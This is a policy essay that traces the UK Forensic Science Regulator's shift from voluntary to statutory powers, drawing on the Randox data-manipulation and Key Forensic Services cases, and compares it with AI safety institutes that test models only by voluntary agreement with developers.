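# The UK Forensic Science Regulator's record and what it implies for an AI standards authority

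## The forensic regulator and the AI safety institutes

The Forensic Science Regulator is the public office that sets quality standards for forensic science in England and Wales. Ministers created the post in 2007 without an Act of Parliament, so it was non-statutory. For about fifteen years the Regulator could publish standards, advise and persuade, but a laboratory that ignored the advice broke no law. The Regulator's first annual report (Forensic Science Regulator, 2009) described a scheme that relied on "voluntary adherence" by the police.

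AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, work under a similar limit today. Ministers and the public look to them for some assurance that the models are safe, but the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart rely on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to give them access voluntarily.

The forensic case is useful because the same regulator has worked both without and with legal powers. Parliament granted the powers in an Act of 2021, and the record since then is shorter than the one before. The comparison cannot cleanly isolate the effect of the powers, because police budgets, the market for forensic services and the technology all changed over the same years.

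### What forensic units do, and who relies on them

A forensic unit is any organisation, or part of one, that carries out forensic science. Some are companies and many are departments inside police forces. One unit might produce DNA profiles from swabs, another might measure the drugs in a driver's blood, and a third might work out a car's speed from CCTV footage. The Regulator now divides the field into 51 forensic science activities and regulates each one separately. The field is scattered, and when Gary Pugh became Regulator in 2021, he began by asking whom he regulated and learned that nobody had a list. He recalled this in evidence to peers in December 2025, printed in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025).

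The police are in effect the only buyer of commercial forensic work in England and Wales. One company now supplies more than 80% of the forensic science that the 43 forces there receive from outside, according to Lord Mair, the committee's chair, in The House's *Forensic science in England and Wales is failing the public*. Juries and defendants most need the results to be right, since a verdict or a prison sentence may depend on them, but neither has any part in choosing the laboratory.

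Errors are hard to see from that position. A blood-drug concentration reaches the courtroom as a number in a written statement, and a wrong number looks just like a right one. Pugh told the peers that a DNA profile or a drug reading comes out of a system of people, methods and procedures, so an honest expert can vouch for a result that someone else got wrong. A defence expert might catch the mistake, but Mair describes the legal aid that pays for such experts as limited and often painful to obtain.

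A single flawed method can also force a review of hundreds or even thousands of results, as the Forensic Science Regulator (2021) warned in a newsletter on the new Act. Probably the largest failure Pugh dealt with in office involved a company that tested drivers' blood for drugs and had met every requirement on paper. The failure led the authorities to rescind 1,700 prosecutions.

### Why the government created the post

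Worries about wrongful convictions, and about whether competition might lower quality, led to the creation of the post. Emmanuel Nsiah Amoako, a forensic science lecturer who wrote his doctorate on the Regulator, traces both worries in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry (Amoako, in *Written evidence from Dr Emmanuel Nsiah Amoako*). In 1993 a Royal Commission on Criminal Justice reviewed a run of miscarriages of justice and named unreliable forensic practitioners as a major cause. The commissioners wanted an advisory council to look after quality. They were content for laboratories to charge fees and compete for work, provided the council kept "undue competitiveness" from lowering standards.

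A register of individual forensic practitioners came first, in 1999. Because it covered only individuals, it could do little about the risks that came from prices and contracts as private companies moved into the field. In its 2005 report *Forensic Science on Trial*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for a council to oversee regulation of the forensic market.

Ministers proposed something narrower, a regulator for quality standards. A Home Office minister, Meg Hillier, announced the post on 12 July 2007, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's later response to a review of DNA analysis. The Regulator was to "advise Government and the Criminal Justice System on quality standards". This meant finding out where standards were missing, leading the writing of them, and helping laboratories show that they complied. The Regulator was also to make sure that somebody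 monitored compliance and to report on the general state of quality. The remit gave the Regulator no say over prices, police contracts or who could set up as a forensic provider.

Amoako objects that the government responded to a market problem by creating a standards office. He points out that international laboratory standards already existed and that some British providers were accredited to them before there was a Regulator. This is one critic's view, and it may understate the Regulator's task. Amoako accepts that nobody was coordinating the earlier effort, and getting dozens of separate organisations to work to the same requirements is substantial work even when the requirements already exist.

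He is more convincing when he says that officials never settled what the post was for. The 2007 announcement gave the Regulator an advisory role. Two years later, the Regulator's annual report described the principal role as to "establish and monitor compliance with" standards. When the policing minister Nick Hurd (2017) told Parliament of a reappointment, the job included "encouraging compliance". By 2021 the Regulator's newsletter was describing the post as having existed from the start to "ensure compliance". If laboratories did not comply, the Regulator could still have done its job as an adviser but would have failed at ensuring compliance, and for most of this period it had no legal power to compel them.

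### Four separate jobs

In England and Wales, different bodies are responsible for writing a forensic standard, assessing laboratories against it, enforcing it, and deciding what evidence a court may hear.

Much of the standard-writing happens internationally. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, and it applies to laboratories that test drinking water as well as those that profile DNA. The Regulator adds requirements specific to forensic work. These appeared in a series of non-statutory codes from 2011, and since October 2023 they have been in a statutory code of practice, the Code. The model has stayed much the same. A forensic unit must validate its methods, demonstrate that its staff are competent and work to documented procedures.

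The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) carries out the assessments. It is a non-profit company funded by the fees it charges the organisations it assesses. Accreditation is a formal finding by an independent body that an organisation is competent to do a stated activity to a stated standard. It covers only the activities it names, and it applies to the organisation rather than to individual scientists. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) points out to its lawyers in *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code* that a unit moving to a new laboratory needs fresh accreditation even if its people and procedures are unchanged. UKAS accredits roughly 2,500 organisations, of which about 92 do forensic work. Its chief executive, Matt Gantley, told the peers that UKAS is "not a regulator".

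Accreditation is also weaker evidence that any given test result is reliable than the word might suggest. UKAS assesses whether a laboratory has a sound system and can run it, not whether the laboratory ran it properly for every test. The company whose drug-driving test results led to the 1,700 rescinded prosecutions held full accreditation.

Before the 2021 Act, no one was legally responsible for enforcement. Police forces could require accreditation in their contracts with private companies, but no such contract covered their own in-house units. The Regulator can now demand information from a unit under investigation. It can also issue a compliance notice, which requires the unit to take specified steps and can prohibit an activity until the unit has taken them.

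Judges alone decide, case by case, what evidence a court may hear. Parliament did not bar evidence from units that fall short of the Code, and the CPS advises prosecutors that falling short does not by itself make evidence unreliable or inadmissible. A jury can therefore hear findings from a laboratory that lacks accreditation, unless the Regulator has issued a notice that forbids the work.

### The AI safety institutes

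The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and a month after the forensic Code took effect. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), announcing the change in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by its own account, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025),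 a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan. Testing was still voluntary in August 2026, when Narayan declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The United States announced its own institute at the same summit and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes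 confusion among federal agencies*). The center still uses "voluntary agreements" with developers, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among its tasks. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News (2026).

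These institutes do only part of what the forensic bodies together do. CAISSI helps industry write voluntary standards. Both institutes also carry out assessments, but they mostly test the product itself, whereas UKAS assesses an organisation's competence against a published standard. When the British institute opened, its parent department observed that developers' own safety research followed "no common standard in quality or consistency". Neither institute enforces anything. The largest gap is in who makes the final decision. A judge with no stake in the laboratory decides whether a jury hears its evidence, but under voluntary testing the company that built an AI model decides whether to release it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could compel access to models for testing and set conditions on their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model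 testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

### Dates and office-holders

The Regulator's powers came into force in stages because most of the Act could not take effect until the Code had been written and an enforcement process designed.

- July 2007: ministers announce the post of Forensic Science Regulator.
- 2012: the government closes the Forensic Science Service, the state-owned laboratory service. Private companies and police units take over its work.
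- April 2021: the Forensic Science Regulator Act becomes law.
- July 2022: the Regulator's power to investigate takes effect.
- 2 October 2023: version 1 of the Code comes into force and applies to 34 of the 51 defined activities. The Regulator can now issue compliance notices.
- 2 October 2025: version 2 of the Code replaces version 1. Two more activities come under regulation that month.

Four people have held the post, not counting Rupert Shute, who was interim Regulator in the months before May 2021. Andrew Rennison started in February 2008. When the Home Office minister James Brokenshire renewed the appointment, he still described the remit as advisory (*Forensic science regulator*, 2011). Rennison told MPs in March 2013 that he had achieved all he could on a voluntary basis (Research Professional News, 2013), and he left the following year. Gillian Tully took over in November 2014,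 and her second term ran to November 2020. Gary Pugh, a former director of forensic services at the Metropolitan Police, started in May 2021, a few weeks after the Act became law, and wrote the first statutory Code. His successor, Marc Bailey, came from the medicines regulator in July 2025 (UK Parliament, *Appointment of the Forensic Science Regulator*, 2025). Bailey told the peers that forensic regulation seemed to him "extremely young" compared with the system he had left, which is about thirty years old.

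## How the regulator worked without powers, 2008 to 2021

Andrew Rennison and Gillian Tully, the Regulators for most of this period, had no powers of their own, so they had to rely on others with influence over laboratories, chiefly the police forces that bought the laboratories' work and the judges who decided whether to admit it as evidence. Compliance was very uneven. Early in 2018 Tully told MPs that the large commercial laboratories had been "extremely compliant" for many years, that police units were far behind, and that one- and two-person firms were the worst of all. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recorded her evidence in a report published that year.

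### Codes and deadlines

From 2014 the Regulator made the non-statutory codes part of accreditation, so UKAS assessors began to check the forensic requirements along with the general ones in ISO/IEC 17025. In the year to October 2017 they made 23 such visits and recorded more than 700 failures to conform. But UKAS did not visit units that never applied for accreditation, and as late as 2019 Tully could not say how many such units were supplying the courts.

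The regulator set accreditation deadlines of October 2017 for digital forensics units, October 2018 for fingerprint bureaux and October 2020 for crime scene investigators, but there was no penalty for missing them.

When the digital deadline passed, 17 of about 46 police providers held any accreditation for digital forensics. Tully called the increase impressive, since only one force had held it 18 months earlier, but most providers still had none. The crime scene deadline was extended by a year because UKAS could not visit sites during the pandemic. By late 2020, one police collaboration, covering Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire, had gained accreditation for high-volume crimes. In the *Annual Report*, Tully (2021) expected only about 30% of forces to have even one accredited crime scene hub by the new date.

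Fingerprint comparison has the fullest history, which *Annual Report* (Tully, 2019) sets out year by year. In 2011 the Court of Appeal criticised fingerprint examiners' practice, including their failure to keep notes as they worked. The judges asked the Regulator to ensure "common quality standards enforced through a robust and accountable system", although the Regulator had no enforcement powers. A draft standard followed in 2013, and the deadline was set in 2014. The Regulator paid for workshops in 2015 and again in 2017, when some bureaux still did not accept that examiners needed to take notes. Around the start of 2018 every bureau told the responsible police chief, Rachel Swann, that its status was "green". Tully told MPs that year that she expected 13 bureaux to be ready, but three were ready in October.

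The remaining bureaux moved towards accreditation because of a separate law. A 2009 European Union decision required member states to use accredited laboratories for fingerprints and DNA. Britain opted out in 2013 and back in three years later, and ministers wrote the requirement into domestic regulations that took effect in March 2019. Tully expected about 80% of bureaux to be accredited by then, and at the end of 2020 only one still was not. She thought it would be hard to make a clearer case than this for giving the Regulator statutory powers.

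The episode is strong evidence that a legal duty changes priorities, though the duty was not the only cause. National police bodies gave the bureaux technical help at the same time, and prosecutors had said they would stop using unaccredited laboratories. The regulations themselves carried no penalties. The shift also slowed progress on digital forensics markedly, because forces moved their limited staff and money to fingerprints.

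### Contracts with commercial laboratories

Police forces had more influence over a private laboratory than the Regulator did, because they could decline to buy from it. By 2011 every outside laboratory that worked for the police had to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. When the Forensic Science Service closed in 2012, ministers assured MPs that its work would go only to accredited private providers.

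This worked for the established laboratories but not for the growing number of digital forensics firms. Tully (2018) found in her *Annual Report* that forces had awarded contracts to low-cost digital firms without checking properly whether they would meet the accreditation deadline, and many did not. She was assured that later tenders required compliance, but some forces kept buying case by case from unaccredited suppliers. The large laboratories put the overhead of accreditation at about 15% to 20%, so a firm without accreditation could underbid one that had paid for it. Tully thought the laboratories' complaint about this was "very fair".

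Defence lawyers had even less room to insist on quality. Legal aid generally obliged solicitors to accept the lowest quote. It paid a drugs expert £72 an hour, which had to cover a sole trader's premises, equipment and insurance before any spending on accreditation. The Law Gazette reported that Tully paid for trial assessments of the firms that review forensic evidence in existing cases, and that UKAS concluded an existing international standard would suit the work. These reviews still had no agreed standard at the end of 2020, and Tully blamed legal aid funding.

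### Expert evidence in court

In theory, judges could have done much of the enforcing. The Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, gradually required more of experts. From 2014 an expert's report had to include information about the reliability of the evidence. From 2017 experts had to make formal declarations, and from 2019 they had to disclose to whoever had hired them anything that might undermine their credibility. Tully asked units that fell short of the standards to tell the court and explain how they had compensated. Opposing lawyers could then challenge the evidence, and a judge could exclude it.

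In January 2018 the regulator warned that providers not moving towards compliance would gradually lose work and face more challenges in court. Three years later she reported that, in a substantial number of cases, solicitors and police were still instructing experts who had failed to meet the standards or whom judges had repeatedly criticised.

The rules had little visible effect, and it is unclear why. Michael Stockdale, a law professor at Northumbria University, searched two legal databases on Tully's behalf and found few appeals that mentioned them. The rules may have had an effect that didn't show up in appeals, by discouraging lawyers from offering weak evidence. Lawyers may also have found it easier to question an expert's qualifications than a scientific method. Only one of the nine organisations that train barristers seems to have adopted a suggested module on statistics. Tully suspected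 that many reports presented opinion as fact, which gave the other side nothing obvious to challenge. She and Stockdale agreed that only research could settle the matter.

Tully (2020) wrote in the *Annual Report* that courts should get a clear explanation of the science, the data and the limitations, and should not have to judge which expert was "better".

### Publicity and persuasion

The regulator could also use the annual reports to embarrass police forces. In 2019 Tully named three forces (Devon and Cornwall, City of London, and Gloucestershire) that had not even applied for fingerprint accreditation. She named five more that had not finished moving their officers' DNA samples to a database that laboratories use to spot contamination. She also wrote to the chief officers concerned. A minister wrote to chief constables twice that winter about accreditation, according to the Home Office's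 *Implementation Plan* (2019). By late 2020 all but two of the territorial forces had moved their samples, so the pressure may have helped.

Others refused. The Police Staff Council, which negotiates for civilian police employees, would not agree that existing staff must give DNA samples for the same database. Those staff included crime scene investigators, who are among the people most likely to contaminate a scene. The Home Office had asked the Regulator to set standards for forensic databases, but when Tully set one for the National DNA Database, the department's technology staff indicated that they did not plan to meet it. The database still did not meet the standard at the end of 2020, though by then officials had promised to propose another form of assurance.

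Persuasion worked on people who already wanted to improve. Police collision investigators, who reconstruct road crashes, treated the standards as a chance to professionalise. They tested their methods together and, where they found weaknesses, brought in small companies to design better equipment. Persuasion failed in firearms classification. Tully had offered to consider something simpler than accreditation if police chiefs would design an adequate system of checks, but nobody did. Even national police leaders who were keen could not commit individual forces, each of which had its own chief constable, elected commissioner and budget.

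### Whether buyers made the difference

One explanation for much of this record is that standards took hold where a buyer could refuse unaccredited work and lagged where the police supplied themselves. The large laboratories complied because they had to win tenders, while a police fingerprint bureau was unlikely to lose its own force as a customer. Lord Mair told peers in April 2021 that in-house police staff did about 80% of forensic work for law enforcement by value (Hansard, 2021), so most of the field had little of this pressure to comply.

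The small firms fit this account poorly, because they sold their services in a market and still complied least. Their buyers could have refused them, but police forces wanted cheap digital work and legal aid steered solicitors to the lowest price, so the power to refuse did not improve quality.

Pressure from customers does not easily explain why most fingerprint bureaux gained accreditation, since they had no more outside customers in 2019 than in 2017. The Scottish Police Authority also gained accreditation for its fingerprint work without a threat from a commercial buyer. It did so in 2016, after a public inquiry recommended it, and then helped to train bureaux in England and Wales.

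Forensic units seem to have complied when somebody they depended on might stop accepting their work. For the large laboratories, this was a police procurement team. For the fingerprint bureaux, from 2018, it was the prosecutors and the courts. Most police digital units and small defence experts never faced a credible threat that their work would be refused.

Tully judged that police units lacked the resources to meet the standards on time without delaying casework. She also had evidence, which she called anecdotal, that forces did much better when a local leader cared about quality than when the attitude was "we're OK as we are".

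### What voluntary regulation achieved

Tully thought she could get 80% to 90% compliance without powers but would never get the rest. Between 2014 and 2020, the number of organisations with some forensic accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 rose from 50 to 70, and the number that had also shown they followed the Regulator's codes rose from two to 48.

DNA analysis was the strongest discipline. The laboratories knew how often they made errors and what kinds, and every quarter the Regulator, UKAS and the Home Office's database unit reviewed their performance together. The 2018 regulations covered DNA as well as fingerprints, so compliance was no longer purely voluntary, but the large commercial laboratories had already been meeting the standards for years. Some police units also found the effort worthwhile. After West Midlands Police standardised its computer forensics to gain accreditation, it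 had fewer defence challenges and court appearances, which freed staff to examine more devices.

In 2020, no image comparison expert held the required accreditation. These experts compare faces or objects in pictures, often from CCTV, and courts hear from them frequently. Tully described examples of poor practice as "numerous".

The best result of these years may be that forensic units got into the habit of admitting mistakes. Referrals to the Regulator rose from 34 in 2014–15 to 133 in 2019–20. Tully read this as a sign that units were finding and reporting problems they would once have kept quiet. The breakdown by risk gives her some support. High-risk referrals fell from a peak of 14 in 2016–17 to three, while low-risk ones multiplied, though she thought it too early to call the fall a trend. The codes required units to report serious failures, but she could not punish a unit for staying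 silent, so reporting depended a good deal on trust. When Parliament considered legislation, she worried that opening the Regulator's files to freedom of information requests would make organisations wary of giving her information.

None of this establishes that forensic results became more reliable. The Regulator measured success by counting standards published, organisations accredited and failures investigated. Amoako, who asked in a 2021 article with the legal scholar Carole McCartney whether the office was fit for purpose, complains mainly that these counts measure activity and cannot show whether failures became rarer or less serious. He also thinks the post's purpose was too unsettled to provide anything definite to measure against. The Home Office conceded much the same point about outcomes in 2019, describing accreditation rates as "only proxy measures" that "do not address outcomes".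 Accreditation had also failed to reveal the data manipulation at Randox Testing Services, a toxicology company, which came to light in 2017.

Amoako's criticism is fair, but it applies to critics of voluntary regulation as well as defenders. Without a measure of reliability, nobody can say how much harm the missed deadlines did.

### The campaign for powers

Rennison raised the idea of a legal basis for the role with the Home Office soon after he started, because some providers were ignoring standards that most of the field accepted. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the Home Secretary had assured him in about 2012 that legislation would come. He said he was still waiting and was "incredibly frustrated" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2018).

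The Commons committee first called for the regulator to be given powers in 2011, and wanted this done "immediately". It asked again in 2013 and gave the government until March 2014 to decide. Ministers opened a consultation instead, and did not publish an analysis of the replies until July 2015. The analysis gave no government view. In March 2016 the government promised in a new forensic strategy to grant the powers by the end of that Parliament, but an early election ended the Parliament the following year with no bill introduced.

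In March 2018 Chris Green, a Conservative MP, introduced a private member's bill, one proposed by an individual member rather than the government. Home Office officials helped to write it and ministers supported it. Such bills seldom become law, and Tully and Rennison expected this one to fail. The Commons committee urged the government to give the bill time from its own legislative programme. By early 2019 the bill had stalled in parliamentary procedure, and the Home Office was looking for another way to legislate.

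In May 2019, after hearing from 50 witnesses, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*. It judged the quality and delivery of forensic science in England and Wales "inadequate" and said that the Regulator urgently needed statutory powers. But the committee did not think powers would be enough. It blamed the problems on budget cuts, inconsistent police buying and a lack of leadership from the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice. It wanted a national board to take responsibility for forensic science, a research institute, fair legal aid prices for defence testing, and a Regulator who would oversee the market as well as standards.

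The government accepted the case for giving the regulator powers but did not take up most of the committee's other recommendations. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, introduced another private member's bill, again with government support. It passed its second reading in the Commons unopposed in September 2020, and it passed the Lords and became law in April 2021. On 26 April, three days before it became law, peers finally debated their 2019 report. Lord Patel, who had chaired the inquiry, counted nine reports on forensic science in ten years. Baroness Walmsley reminded the minister that the committee had called the delay over powers "embarrassing".

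Giving the regulator powers took ten years, although ministers had accepted the idea for at least half of that time. Tully reported that the government attributed the delay to pressure on parliamentary time. That is believable as a partial explanation, but governments find time for the bills they care about, and a short bill that passed its main Commons vote unopposed would not have needed much. The Lords committee's finding about leadership probably explains more. Two departments shared responsibility for forensic science, and neither made the bill a priority.

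The partial success of the voluntary system may also have weakened the case for statutory powers. In its consultation, the government stressed that new law should not add to the burden on providers, since most were already cooperating.

### What providers expected from powers

Between October 2018 and March 2019, while Green's bill was before Parliament, Amoako and McCartney interviewed 18 people in the field by telephone about what they thought the bill would do (*Swapping Carrots for Sticks*, 2022). Four worked for police units, seven for private companies, three of which had no accreditation, and seven were independent, mostly academics and consultants. Amoako and McCartney found many of them through the UKAS directory of accredited organisations and others through parliamentary inquiries, so the sample leans towards people who already took part in the system. One small firm declined to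 be interviewed because it had to manage its relationship with the Regulator carefully.

Most interviewees expected legal powers for the regulator to create urgency, above all in police forces. The police participants agreed, admitting to missed deadlines and saying that senior officers did not understand or support accreditation. One thought that a legal requirement would turn accreditation from "something nice to have" into "something essential". Several pointed to the fingerprint bureaux, where they had just seen a legal requirement have this effect.

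The same people had serious doubts, and their views did not depend simply on whether they worked for the police or a private provider. Most worried that a ban on unaccredited work would drive out small, competent firms that could not afford the assessments, and defendants rely heavily on those firms. One sole trader had already stopped offering services that needed accreditation, before the Regulator had any powers. Some feared that units would pursue accreditation and forget its purpose. A police participant thought this had already happened with fingerprints, where forces wanted to satisfy the separate legislation and had lost sight of why quality mattered. Others thought that a Regulator who could stop a laboratory from working would in effect be deciding what evidence a court could hear.

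Amoako and McCartney concluded that the benefits of enforcement might prove illusory, because the bill did nothing about underfunding, which they saw as the root of the problem. Eighteen forecasts cannot establish that, but they are specific enough to compare with what happened later. Many of the interviewees also doubted that the Regulator's small staff could meaningfully inspect police forces and companies. A former director of a private forensic company said they would prefer no powers at all to powers without a proper effect.

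## Laboratory failures under voluntary accreditation

The Regulators asked for legal powers mainly because some forensic units stayed outside accreditation, a problem the law can address by obliging them to take part. But the largest failure of the period happened inside an accredited toxicology laboratory, where staff allegedly falsified quality checks. Assessors who visit from time to time can miss deliberate concealment. A year after that failure came to light, one of the main commercial laboratories ran out of money, which neither accreditation nor enforcement powers would have prevented.

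### Randox Testing Services and Trimega Laboratories

Randox Testing Services tested blood, hair and urine for drugs at laboratories in Manchester and Belfast. It worked mainly for the police, and 42 forces had sent it material, according to the BBC's *Police drop drug-testing probe over lack of funds*. About three-quarters of the cases that later came into doubt were traffic cases. The others included sexual and violent crimes and unexplained deaths. Drug-driving cases were especially vulnerable to unreliable results. A driver can be guilty of having more than a set amount of a drug in the blood, so the case may depend on the laboratory's measurement.

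Toxicologists usually analyse samples in batches, with control samples of known drug content. If the instrument misreads the controls, the batch has failed and the laboratory should run it again. Tully reported that someone at the Manchester laboratory had manipulated the quality control data, apparently to make failed batches look like passes. The laboratory then gave the police results it should have discarded. The company says the alleged manipulation changed data but did not affect the samples. A result from a failed batch might still have been correct, but nobody could be sure that it was.

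The problem surfaced after someone raised a concern with Randox about testing in a single drug-driving case, according to The Justice Gap's *Police reckon 10,000 cases affected by ‘data manipulation’ in biggest forensics scandal*. In January 2017 Randox reported the suspected manipulation to the Regulator and to Greater Manchester Police, which it describes as "whistleblowing" in its *Response to Greater Manchester Police Decision* (2024). It suspended and later dismissed two employees, and stopped forensic toxicology in Manchester. Randox held ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation throughout, and the usual quality checks had not caught the problem.

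Investigators found more manipulation as they worked through the data. In April Tully advised the police that they could not rely on any result of the affected drug tests, from any site. She later dated the unreliable period from November 2013, and she was confident enough in the company's alcohol tests and initial drug screens to exclude them. She found no indication that managers had pressed staff to repeat fewer batches or offered them improper incentives.

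The police inquiry then spread to Trimega Laboratories, which had gone into administration in April 2014. Randox had bought equipment from Trimega's receiver. All seven suspects had worked at Trimega, and three had later moved to Randox. Trimega's customers included local authorities, lawyers and employers, and family court judges had relied on its tests.

A family court case had already exposed failings at Trimega, but nobody passed the judge's criticism to an oversight body. Tully told the Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2018 that laboratories doing criminal work under her codes had to report serious failures to her, but the family courts had no such arrangement and no central record of what judges had said. She described the problem as "infecting, almost, the criminal justice system".

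### Results in doubt and convictions overturned

By December 2018 police chiefs had identified more than 10,500 criminal cases that the alleged manipulation at Randox might have affected. The police also looked into 17,000 Trimega results. Nobody has shown how many of the results behind either figure were false. Hurd (2017) told Parliament that the government was treating every Trimega test from 2010 to 2014 as potentially unreliable, although it was unclear how many had been manipulated.

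Enough of the original sample survived to retest the vast majority of the Randox cases, and the company agreed to pay for this at an independent laboratory. Tully described the strain on a very small profession in England and Wales, where only 12 fully qualified toxicologists were able to report casework. She expected the retesting to take two to three years, with the cases of people in prison or close to trial finished by mid-2018.

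Retesting could not always establish what the first test should have shown, because some drugs break down in storage. A sample that was over the legal limit in 2014 might be under it three years later. Tully told MPs that in such a case it was impossible to say whether there had been a miscarriage of justice.

Trimega's samples could not be retested because the company had kept poor records of who had handled them and any that remained had degraded. Hurd warned that some of its customers might never be identified. The government asked councils to check their child protection files, and it allowed parents to apply to the family court, without a fee, to change or end an order. It thought it unlikely that anyone had decided a child's future on a drug test alone.

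Courts cleared more than 40 people convicted of drug-driving, and the authorities dropped about 50 other drug-driving cases. The Justice Gap's *Seven-year investigation into forensic evidence tampering collapses* describes one of the drivers, a 26-year-old scaffolder who received a 12-month ban and a £480 fine and lost his job before a court overturned his conviction. These 90 or so cases are less than 1% of those in doubt. They are a poor guide to how many results were wrong, because some of the prosecutions did not use toxicology and retests of degraded samples could be misleading in either direction.

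### How the police inquiry ended

On 29 November 2024 Greater Manchester Police announced it would take no further action against the seven suspects. The inquiry had lasted seven years and cost £2 million (Keeling, 2024, *GMP £2million probe into lab staff is shelved after 7 YEARS*). The force said it could not get the money to analyse an "unprecedented mass of materials". Assistant Chief Constable Rick Jackson called the outcome frustrating for people whose cases might have been miscarriages of justice, and did not rule out reopening the inquiry if the resources and technology became available.

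The decision left basic facts unsettled, including how many cases were affected. In June 2019 a justice minister, Edward Argar, had told Parliament that the police would try to establish that number. About two weeks after the inquiry closed, a member of the public asked the force how many of the 10,500 cases it had found to involve manipulation. The force replied a week later that it did not hold the information (Greater Manchester Police, *Freedom of Information Request Reference No*, 2024).

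No court has tried any of the suspects, and nobody has proved who altered the data, how often or why. Tully treated the manipulation as established and judged the results too unreliable to use. Randox still calls the manipulation alleged, but it dismissed two people over it.

Gary Pugh, who was Regulator by then, responded within days in *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (2024). He pointed out that the Regulator had had no statutory powers to investigate or enforce when the inquiry began. He was working with the force to gain access to its material so that he could learn lessons, take any appropriate regulatory action and amend the Code if necessary. His predecessor, Tully, had promised a report on the lessons once the criminal proceedings were over, but nearly eight years after Randox raised the alarm, Pugh was still trying to obtain the evidence for it.

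### Whether powers would have changed the Randox case

In January 2017 Tully could join the investigation because Randox cooperated. She could advise the police about which results to trust, but she had no power to give orders. An order to stop work would probably have added little, since Randox had already halted the Manchester work itself and the police went on to suspend their contracts with it. The advice about Belfast came three months later, but by Tully's account investigators were still discovering the extent of the manipulation.

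A power to demand records would have been useful only after somebody suspected a problem, and by then the company was handing them over. Such cooperation seems to be usual, as Pugh wrote in his last annual report that organisations generally cooperated fully without his having to use his powers. The case for such a power is stronger for the years that followed. Tully told laboratories in the Forensic Science Regulator's *FSR Newsletter 29* (2017) that she could not discuss the details or the suspects' motives because of the police inquiry. With her own power to investigate, she might have established how the laboratory's controls failed without waiting for a prosecution. The gain is uncertain, because she would probably still have had to avoid prejudicing a trial.

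Inspection is harder to judge, because UKAS already had access to the laboratory and its assessors missed the manipulation. A government inspector who relied on watching staff at work would have had the same difficulty. UKAS responded by putting more weight on "vertical audit", in which an assessor follows one case from start to finish, down to the raw data. Tully thought this more likely to expose manipulation than watching staff carry out a range of tasks. UKAS also planned to vary its visits so that laboratories could not predict what it would check.

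Even a thorough auditor needs a record of changes. In the year to October 2017, UKAS found forensic units where staff shared a computer login. Little of the software in use allowed an auditor to trace each change to the raw data.

Randox did not yet have the additional accreditation to the Regulator's codes, which is the best evidence that tougher regulation could have prevented the failure. The codes required laboratories to separate responsibilities, which makes it harder for one person to alter a result unnoticed, and weak separation appears to have been a factor at Randox. Under the version Tully published, laboratories could wait until October 2017 to meet these requirements. A legal duty might have made them comply sooner.

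Her advisory council concluded that no reasonable set of requirements could be guaranteed to stop skilled staff determined to cheat, and that the cost of extra safeguards had to be weighed against the risk. The drug-driving failure that Pugh later dealt with, at another fully accredited company, gives some support to the council's caution.

Tully asked the other major toxicology laboratories to audit a random selection of their own cases, including the raw data. None reported any manipulation. The results were only modestly reassuring, because the laboratories were checking themselves and the samples were small. Tully thought the audits would probably have revealed widespread manipulation but could easily have missed a few cases.

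She also tried to make it easier for staff to report concerns. Those who reported to her might have had no legal protection, because the Regulator was not on the official list of people to whom whistleblowers can report with protection. Ministers said they could add the post once it had a statutory basis. Meanwhile, she began work on an anonymous reporting service. Pugh told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in 2025 that experts working for the defence were another key source of reports, since they examine a laboratory's work in detail. A query about one driver's test exposed the Randox problem, so encouraging such reports may do more against hidden manipulation than adding routine visits.

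### Key Forensic Services

Key Forensic Services, which held accreditation, went into administration on 26 January 2018. It was one of three companies that together carried out about 90% of the non-digital forensic work that police bought, according to the Home Office's *Forensics Review* (2019). The police paid to keep it running for three months while it finished its outstanding work, and a buyer then took it over. Tully told MPs that without emergency funding the collapse could have jeopardised thousands of cases.

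Detecting this failure did not require an inspector, and there had been plenty of warning. Laboratories told the review that prices in key areas fell by 26% to 45% between 2013 and 2017. Estimated police spending on outside forensic work dropped from £112 million in 2012–13 to £80 million two years later, and the market was worth about £55 million after the contracts of 2016–17. Laboratories also faced financial penalties for late results. Some police staff admitted to the review that results rushed out in three days could sit on an investigator's desk for weeks.

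Two smaller suppliers had already closed in 2017. One, Forensic Telecommunications Services, which examined digital devices, stopped trading that April. The police had to work hard to recover data from the company, and Tully warned that the record of who had held the evidence might be incomplete. A business failure could therefore damage evidence even in cases where the scientists had made no mistake.

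Tully's annual report, dated a week before Key Forensic Services went into administration, warned that low prices made forensic companies more likely to fail and that preventing such failures would be better than planning for them. Once the company was insolvent, she had no money to offer and no say over police contracts.

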